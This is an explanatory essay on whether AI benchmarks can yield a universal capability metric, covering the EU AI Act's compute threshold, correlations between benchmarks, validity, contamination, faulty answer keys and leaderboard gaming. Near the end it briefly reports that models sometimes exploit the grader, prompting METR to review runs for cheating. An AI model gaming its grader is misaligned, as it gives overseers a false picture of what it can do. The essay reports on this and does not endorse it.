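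Reuel and colleagues call the fragmentation of reporting a coordination problem, and doubt that one more standard would solve it. Their own system gathers existing results and flags what is missing, without setting a pass mark. Incentives partly explain why agreement is hard. A leading developer could make a metric popular by always reporting it, but would prefer one on which its own models lead. Independent testers have more reason to want a common measure, but they need access to the models. Dave and colleagues also point out that some testers are paid by the companies they evaluate.

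Governments can adopt a metric without anyone else's agreement, and the European Union has already written one into law. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out how the EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total. A company can estimate this total without running any benchmarks.

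Besides using compute, officials can assess a model's capabilities with suitable technical methods, including benchmarks, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, which reproduces the law. The Commission can decide that a model below the compute threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It must also amend the threshold and add to the benchmarks and indicators as the technology changes. The Act's preamble, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, describes the compute figure as an initial threshold that measures of capability should supplement. The preamble also allows for the number of people a model may affect, which is separate from its capability.

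Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability. Ho and colleagues tentatively estimated that algorithms become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations in 2026 would be as capable as one trained with about 200 times as many in 2023. If that is even roughly right, a fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models every year.

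The threshold also excludes computation after training. Many current models score higher when they use more computation to answer a question, but the extra operations don't count towards $10^{25}$. The same model can therefore perform differently at two settings while its total under the rule stays the same.

The rule also has a problem at the other end, because training budgets have grown. Bertuzzi reported in April (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026) that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Companies like stable rules, which gives regulators a reason to keep a threshold even after it stops measuring what they wanted it to.

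The EU has thus shown that a regulator can impose a measure, and companies outside Europe have to pay attention to it if they want to sell there. But the EU needed only to separate models that attract extra duties from those that don't. The law doesn't treat a model with $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations as twice as capable as one with $2 \times 10^{25}$, and no customer has to choose a model by its training compute. An official ranking would be a much larger step, and the Act refers to several criteria, which makes a ranking seem less likely.

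### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, developers will keep announcing models with different sets of tests, chosen to suit each model. Companies that buy AI will keep running their own trials. If the Commission revises the threshold, it will probably add other indicators to compute instead of replacing compute with one capability score. Developers will also use the tactics they used on Chatbot Arena on any index popular enough to affect sales.

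Most of this argument is compatible with one widely quoted index existing alongside hundreds of specialised tests. That index would still be a universal metric in the social sense, because nearly everyone would recognise it and use it for a first comparison. The argument gives strong reasons to doubt that one number could be enough for every decision, but much weaker reasons to doubt that one number could become the usual starting point.

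The argument would be weaker if the leading companies all published the same independently measured index at every release, even when their model ranked third, and if regulators and large customers began to use it too. That would show that developers' incentives to choose favourable metrics are weaker than they look. The index would also have to keep its standing after all its original tests had been replaced.

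Private trials like the ones at EPAM could refute this argument most directly. Researchers could look at several hundred companies that had each tested a shortlist of models on their own work, and count how often the model with the highest general score won. If it nearly always did, the variety of purposes would matter far less than Raji and colleagues suppose, and most of those trials would be a waste of money.

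## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability

A universal metric in the strictest sense would measure one ability that underlies every score. If such an ability exists, a model with more of it should do better on almost any test. Models roughly fit this pattern, but a single ability is only one possible explanation.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Suppose five models take a maths test and a coding test. From best to worst, they finish in the order A, B, C, D, E in maths and B, A, C, E, D in coding. The rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With $n$ models, and $d$ for the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

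$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Four of the models move by one place, so $\sum d^2 = 4$ and the correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

Epoch AI compared every pair among 17 benchmarks this way and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's notes on its method swap these two figures, probably by mistake.) A maths test therefore predicts models' ranking on a coding test almost as well as their ranking on another maths test.

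Principal component analysis summarises many tests at once. It looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, and this sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the five-model example, the first component is the sum of a model's two ranks and accounts for 90% of the variance. The second is the difference between the two ranks and accounts for the other 10%. Two unrelated tests would split the variance equally. If $p$ tests all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, the first component's share is

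$$\frac{1 + (p-1)r}{p}$$

For 17 tests, that is 6% if they are unrelated and 75% if every correlation is 0.73.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure, with the first component accounting for about half the variance in the scores behind the ECI. The main benchmarks all have weights between 0.19 and 0.30, so this component is close to a simple average.

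Only one other component is larger than random data would produce, and only barely. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to two tests of visual understanding and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values on this component are all Claude models, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". A model with a high value is better at long computer tasks, and worse at images and advanced maths, than its general level suggests. More recent models fit the pattern too, since GPT-6 Astra had a higher overall ECI than Claude Fable 5.1 but a lower one for software engineering.

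Scores on different tests agree closely enough to help rank models on tests they haven't taken. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), BenchPress, a method that predicts a model's missing scores from its known ones, put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart.

### Models released years apart

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. For example, two models might come out each year for five years, with each year's pair beating all earlier models at both maths and coding. Within each pair, the model that is better at maths might be worse at coding. Someone choosing between the two newest models would then find that the tests rank them in opposite orders. But across all ten models, the rank correlation between the tests would be 0.94, because each model's two ranks differ by only one place.

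Epoch AI acknowledges the problem. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests. Some pairs of benchmarks may also have as few as five models in common. If two tests ranked five models at random, the correlation would be 0.8 or higher about one time in 15.

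The principal component analysis leaves out benchmarks created before 2023. This may be one reason its first component accounts for only half the variance, compared with 75% in the other analysis, although the two analyses also differ in other ways.

Differences in model size have a similar effect. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Part of this arises because bigger models are better at most things. When Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's number of parameters could predict, the correlation fell to a still moderate 0.48.

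### "Deep" and "contingent"

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In one, which it calls a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything.

In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities. Similarly, a rich school may have both a better orchestra and a better football team than a poor one, even though practising music doesn't make anyone better at football.

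AI has produced both narrow and general systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialised systems on a range of language tasks.

Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on long coding tasks, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend large sums on reinforcement learning for particular industries. This may be stronger evidence, because they would need less of this training if skills carried over easily. But they might spend the money even if training in one field helped considerably in others.

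Benchmark scores could correlate because they reflect one general ability, or because developers are working on the same things. Either explanation would produce nearly the same scores today. If there is one general ability, an index built from maths and coding tests would also be a good guide to untested tasks. If the correlation depends on developers' choices, the index would be a good guide only to the kinds of task they are working on, and only while they all work on roughly the same ones. In that case, if OpenAI gave up on coding and Anthropic gave up on maths, the index could quickly become useless for comparing their models, even if its formula stayed the same.

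### The same dispute about human intelligence

Psychologists have argued about a very similar pattern for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a general factor, $g$, contributes to performance in every subject, alongside an ability specific to each one. If $a_i$ is how strongly subject $i$ depends on $g$, the correlation between two subjects should be

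$$r_{ij} = a_i a_j$$

This makes the theory testable, because for any four subjects the correlations must satisfy $r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24}$. In Spearman's data, the correlation was 0.83 between classics and French and 0.51 between maths and music, which multiply to 0.42. Pairing classics with maths and French with music gives correlations of 0.70 and 0.57, which multiply to 0.40. The two products are close, as the theory requires.

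In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without any general factor. Suppose a mind has $N$ small, independent abilities, all equally variable, and that test $i$ draws on a random fraction $p_i$ of them. A person's score is the sum of the abilities the test uses. Two tests then share about $p_i p_j N$ abilities, and this overlap is what makes their scores vary together. The variance of each test is proportional to the number of abilities it uses, so the expected correlation is

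$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_i p_j N}{\sqrt{p_i N \cdot p_j N}} = \sqrt{p_i p_j}$$

This is Spearman's formula with $a_i = \sqrt{p_i}$. Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 would appear if every benchmark drew on a random 73% of a model's abilities, even if the model had thousands of abilities and none was general.

In Thomson's theory, tests correlate because they use many of the same abilities, whereas in Epoch's contingent world they may have no abilities in common and correlate only because developers improve everything together. Either cause, or a single ability, could produce a large first component, so its size alone can't show which is responsible.

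### Attempts to count the abilities

Factor analysis is related to principal component analysis and treats each score as the result of a few hidden factors plus error. Researchers using it on AI models disagree about the number of factors. Kearns describes two early attempts. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models and named them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac could not fit a standard theory of human abilities to 591 models, but found one factor that contributed to every test and accounted for 66% of the variance, plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading.

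The ADeLe Team, researchers who prefer to define abilities in advance, thinks such results depend too much on which models and tests go into the analysis. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if some models have more of it than others. The ability to write grammatical sentences, for example, would have distinguished language models a decade ago, but it wouldn't appear as a factor now because they all have it. This doesn't matter much when testing people, because the range of human abilities changes slowly, but a new generation of AI models arrives every few months.

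Kearns suspects that the general factors in earlier work mostly reflect model size. A conventional factor analysis of the 4,395 models produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns then built a statistical model that includes the number of parameters and relates factors to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mainly concerns simple counting and parsing, the second involves reasoning steps and recognising sarcasm, and the third requires keeping track of objects or events over many steps.

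One of Kearns's own results undermines the thesis's conclusion that including model size shows the general factor to be illusory. An analysis with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same three shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. All three new factors also rise with model size, and the method allows factors to correlate, so something general could still underlie them. The new model predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit with a lower average error than a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

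A September 2026 extension of the ECI uses four abilities instead of one. Its developers had added groups of people to the table of AI models, and a single scale could not accommodate both. Most people do nearly perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. In the new formula, the expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

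$$c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's ability on axis $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $c_b$ is the score from guessing. The developers named each axis after looking at the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in late August 2026 |
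|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Not tested |

Four axes predict scores left out of the fit much better than one does. The improvement was about 1,000, with a margin of 33, while the developers' extra assumptions about people and model families added only 107 on the same scale, so most of the improvement came from the additional axes. Including people probably also accounts for some of it, since a single axis can't capture the contrast between puzzles and science questions. AI models on their own might need fewer axes.

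The count of four axes is also uncertain because the table is only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation settled on two different sets of axes. The developers then assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. All ten runs then found the same axes, but four disagreed with the other six about where the human groups and 18 older or smaller models stand, mainly on the agentic axis. The runs still split when the calculation used three axes. The legacy axis may mostly reflect the age of its tests, because nobody since mid-2024 has tested a leading model on the eight benchmarks that define it most purely.

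### Eighteen scales chosen in advance

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 18 things a question can demand, instead of discovering the abilities from scores. These demands include logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding what other people believe. Each has a scale from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people on a sample.

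Questions can be rated by how much they demand of different abilities. If Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away, asking where Sally will look for it may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that rate at least as high on that scale as on any other, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, that level is 4.3 in natural sciences. Adding harder questions would lower the model's percentage of correct answers but should barely change this level, which doesn't depend on how other models perform.

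The 15 models tested rank differently on different abilities. Knowledge depends mostly on size, so large models do best on it. Models trained to reason at length, including some small ones, do better at logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. A single number would hide these differences, which are large enough to affect a choice between a large model without this training and a small model with it.

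They also used the 18 ratings, plus one for how hard a question is to guess, to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, both picked at random, the predictions gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time for familiar kinds of task, 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks, averaged over the models. Using only a model's average score would give 50%, because every question would be assigned the same chance.

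None of this shows that models have 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues chose the scales themselves, and they report that six of them predict success about as well as the full set. They also found that most of the scales are only weakly or moderately correlated, but those correlations are between the demands of questions, and a single ability could in principle meet many different demands. The better evidence against a single ability is that the models' profiles cross, with one model stronger than another on some scales and weaker on others.

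### Rankings after equal preparation

Some of the differences between models' scores may reflect preparation for particular tests more than ability. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) therefore prepared every model equally. They tested 61 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, first training a separate copy of each model on practice material for each benchmark (1,464 copies in total).

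The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it, which means two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs before and about 88% after. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For two maths tests, MathQA and GSM8K, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

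After the training, the first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The models' wide range of sizes makes all these shares high, but it can't explain the increase, because the same models were tested before and after the training. Much of what looks like a second or third ability in ordinary scores may therefore be uneven preparation for the tests.

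Zhang and colleagues call what remains a model's "potential", which rises with the amount of computation in pretraining. For models without instruction training, prediction loss before the extra practice was also a good guide to rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. This supports comparing pretrained models by loss. For models that had already had instruction training, the average tau was only 0.51.

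The results fit the deep view better than the contingent one, but they don't rule out Thomson's. If more computation in pretraining improves thousands of small abilities at once, models given equal practice would still rank in much the same order on every test. The benchmarks are also mostly multiple-choice questions and include none of the long computer tasks on which Claude models stand out. Because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models, nobody has shown that the rankings of the strongest models would converge in the same way.

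A model's score also depends on the choice of practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared one maths model with several different sets of worked solutions, and its score on the same test varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the set. When they instead used reinforcement learning, first on a single solved example and then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, model rankings on MathQA and GSM8K again became much more alike.

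Wang and Heckel also compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. The trained versions had scored 27 points higher on average, but the gap almost disappeared after equal preparation. Versions trained on the output of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model kept an advantage. This suggests that much specialised training mainly teaches a model how to handle a type of test, though some adds a lasting ability.

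### An experiment that could decide

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that is absent from the models' training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. A close match would favour the deep view, because developers couldn't have worked on the task in advance. However, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Well-known benchmarks are also a biased selection, because benchmarks tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them.

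A controlled training experiment would be more decisive, because the researchers would choose what each model is trained on. They could make eleven copies of one pretrained model. Ten would receive the same amount of reinforcement learning, each in a different field, such as coding, chemistry or contract law, and the eleventh would receive none. The researchers would then give all eleven new, private tests in every field.

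Let $G_{ij}$ be the improvement in field $j$ after training in field $i$, compared with the untrained copy. The units would have to be comparable between fields, for example by dividing each gain by the typical spread of current models' scores. The amount that carries over is then

$$T = \frac{\text{average of } G_{ij} \text{ for } i \neq j}{\text{average of } G_{ii}}$$

In a deep world, $T$ would be close to 1, because training in coding would help with contract law about as much as with coding. In a contingent world, $T$ would be close to 0. Thomson's theory predicts a value in between. If each field used a random half of a model's abilities, training in one field would improve half of the abilities that any other field needs, and $T$ would be about 0.5.

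All the copies would need the same short practice with each test's format before taking it, as Wang and Heckel's results show. Otherwise a copy trained in coding might improve at maths only because it had learned to format its answers correctly. The individual values of $G_{ij}$ could also be more informative than the average. If training in coding, maths or physics improved performance in the other two but not in law, models would have a few broad abilities, and a separate index for each would make more sense than a single one.

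Researchers could do this now with open-weight models, preferably of several sizes in case larger ones carry over more of what they learn. Only the leading developers could do it with their own strongest models, and they probably have some results already, since they have to decide how much training to pay for in each field.

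## Whether a benchmark score measures what it names

The correlations in the last section were all between benchmark scores, and a score can reflect things other than the ability the benchmark is named for. A model may do badly on a reasoning test because it gets the answer format wrong, or do well because the questions were in its training data.

### From "reasoning" to a score

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. In a typical problem, a bakery might sell 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, at 3 dollars each, and the model has to work out the day's takings. The benchmark's creators describe it as useful for studying the informal reasoning of language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a worked example of how researchers get from a concept to a claim.

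The concept being measured is reasoning, or more narrowly, multi-step mathematical reasoning. Researchers disagree about what counts as reasoning, so a test that fits one definition may be poor evidence of reasoning under another.

The tasks also test skills other than reasoning. The bakery problem, for example, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model that plans every step correctly but calculates 42 × 3 as 128 will fail, and its score will understate its reasoning ability. GSM8K's creators noticed this and gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not provide one. Bean and colleagues would prefer to let models answer with an expression such as (14 + 28) × 3 and have the scoring program do the arithmetic.

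An answer is marked correct only if it exactly matches the right final answer. If that answer is 126, a model that reaches it through two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks, while a model that writes "a hundred and twenty-six" may get none, depending on how the scoring program reads answers.

A benchmark score can mislead even if the grading is accurate, because a model may have learned the answers in training. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of this contamination.

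The last step is the claim that someone makes based on the score. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths. A developer who cites a GSM8K score as proof that a model reasons well about law or medicine is making a much larger claim, and the score is very weak evidence for it.

### Four kinds of validity

Content validity is how fully a test's tasks cover the important parts of the concept it is meant to measure. AIME, a maths exam that bans calculators, would lack content validity as a test of general calculation, because its problems use numbers that people can handle by hand. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail at calculations with larger numbers.

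A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they agree less well with tests of something else. If two reasoning tests and a vocabulary test all rank models in nearly the same order, the reasoning tests may be measuring something broader than reasoning.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for both in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks (17 of capabilities and 39 of safety). They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, then compared how they ranked the models. Two capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as two with the same label. The wide range of model sizes, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters among the open models, may explain part of this agreement, as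 it did in Kearns's data.

Safety tests with the same label, by contrast, often agreed only weakly, either because some of them don't measure the concept or because researchers use one name for several concepts. One bias test, BBQ, asks about people from different social groups and checks for stereotyped answers. Ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias score, so a model could seem to become less biased just by getting better at working out what a passage implies.

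These results do little to weaken the case for an overall capability index, which doesn't need to separate reasoning from knowledge. They matter more to someone who treats a reasoning score as evidence about reasoning specifically. A single safety index would be much harder to justify, since even tests of the same safety concept often give conflicting results.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance outside the test. A company choosing a coding model wants to know how much of the model's work its engineers will accept. METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their code as a whole, which suggests that scores from automatic checks overstate how much work engineers would accept. Such scores could still have predictive validity if models with higher scores reliably got more of their work accepted.

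### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also examined how well benchmark papers address these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine experts then narrowed these to 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark, and answered the same questions about each.

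About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring, and 47.8% of the definitions in the others were contested. That leaves only about 41% of the benchmarks with a definition that researchers widely agree on.

The experts also looked at how authors chose their questions. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience samples, meaning data that happened to be available, and another 27.0% relied on them in part, though elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the combined total. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

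Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without these, readers can't tell a real lead from luck. If two models each get about 66% on separate sets of 250 questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

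These figures depend on the experts' judgment. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies published without peer review, including some of the ones developers now quote most.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark developers should define the concept they want to measure, and test separately for skills that could interfere, such as following a format. They should choose questions that represent the whole range of tasks, and explain the drawbacks of any data they reuse. They should check for contamination and keep some questions back for later. They should report uncertainty, study the mistakes that models make, and argue explicitly that the benchmark measures the concept. Most of this costs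 little compared with training a model, but developers could follow every recommendation and still disagree about what "reasoning" means.

### Contamination

Developers can fairly easily filter exact copies of test questions out of their training data, but reworded versions are much harder to catch. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded test questions in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question.

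They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since removed those copies.

They then measured how duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half left out of training. Its score on a related test of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. The model seems to have learned how to answer MuSR questions without getting better at reasoning in general.

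The detective test is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it, so the model might have improved without its score rising. Some of the learning did carry over to another programming test, HumanEval, where training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the model's score from 55% to 67%.

In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed in only four reworded copies of each practised MuSR question per 10,000 training examples. On the unpractised half, all three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the version trained without the copies got worse during training. Still, keeping half of a benchmark's questions secret isn't enough to protect its scores, since practice on the public half can raise scores on the secret half too.

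Contamination is also hard to avoid after a benchmark comes out. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, and even restricted benchmarks can reach a model indirectly when developers train it on another model's output.

OpenAI found direct signs that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions. The hidden tests for one task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions don't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.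 OpenAI stopped reporting the score, although its examples don't show how many points memorisation added.

### Wrong answer keys

In the same OpenAI audit, engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

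OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because they were hard, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could solve these 82 without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%. The best model had already scored 80.9%, so the benchmark had very little room left to distinguish better models.

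OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By that estimate, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass, so faulty tasks can raise scores as well as lower them.

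Exams written by specialists have errors too. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved 668 without changes, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the other 689, some of which may be fine. One question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. It asked how often the drafts would be accepted if both models were identical. The correct answer is 100% of the time, but the answer key gave a lower rate. The corrections raised models' scores on the whole exam by 7 to 10 points on average.

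A wrong answer can also spread from one benchmark to another. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that authors often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the mistakes. Of the questions their statistical method flagged as suspicious, 81% were wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. Wrong answers can also help detect contamination, because a model that agrees with an answer key's mistakes unusually often may have seen the key.

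### Prompts and software

Two testers can use the same questions and correct answer key and still get different scores. In the original SWE-bench, some tests could fail a correct solution depending on the operating system or Python version. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can itself be difficult for a model. Carro and colleagues warn that a model used as a grader may favour output from its own family or be influenced by the order of the answers it compares. The amount of thinking effort a tester allows the model can also change the score.

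It is easier to measure how much reported results differ than to explain why. Reuel and colleagues found disagreements between organisations reporting the same measurement, and the prompt, the software or the exact version of the model could explain any of them. No standard correction seems likely to work, because the same configuration change helped one of EPAM's applications and harmed another.

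Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboards would have to publish audit results, any hidden requirements in their tests, their checks for leaked answers and, if a cleaner subset of tasks exists, a second score on that subset. A buyer could then see whether a model's lead depends on tasks known to be faulty.

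### Optimisation for the test

Developers can raise a score by choosing or shaping a model to suit a particular test. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, where Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta. They also ran a small experiment to see how much testing several versions privately can raise a score. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

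LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, since each margin was about 20 points and the gap between their scores was 17. But a developer that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this kind of noise.

LMArena estimates the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of comparisons. Hardly any user would notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. The benefit fades as users vote on the released model, because new votes don't depend on luck in the private tests. If a developer tested more than ten models at once, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

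New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes. According to an LMArena statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version that Meta had customised to appeal to people. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also changed its rules and added the version that people could download. If the rating is supposed to measure how much people like a model's answers, customising a model to be liked is a real improvement. But the rating is misleading if buyers read it as a measure of general capability, or if they get a different version.

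The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says it lets any developer test as many versions as its system can handle, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories during the months they studied, and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was an option. Willison criticised LMArena's first public reply for ignoring the central complaint that companies can pick their best result and hide the rest.

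LMArena has a stronger objection to the training experiment, in which data from the site roughly doubled a model's win rate. Singh and colleagues measured that gain on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, instead of through votes on the site. ArenaHard's rankings normally match the live site's closely (a correlation of 98.6%), but a model trained for one might not gain as much on the other. The experiment shows that the data help on similar questions, but the gain in real votes remains uncertain.

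Another weakness of votes is that a polished answer can hide factual errors. The site's operators, now called Arena, have since added a separate ranking for factual accuracy. Models also sometimes exploit the grader, so METR has people review suspicious runs for cheating.

### When flawed tests still rank models correctly

Most users want to know which model is better, and a test can show that even if every score on it is wrong. If a broken question lowers every model's score by the same number of points, the ranking won't change.

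The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s, whose test images researchers had reused for years. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new images to recreate the test. In one of their comparisons, the 12 models that originally scored highest all did 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points worse on the new images, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.97.

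*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that models with higher ImageNet scores also tend to do better on other image-classification tests, although a model's score isn't the same from one test to another. There is therefore much better evidence for claims about how models rank than for claims about their exact scores, though claims about rank are more modest.

In the main comparison by Zhai and colleagues, correcting Humanity's Last Exam left seven models in the same order, except that two were no longer tied, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

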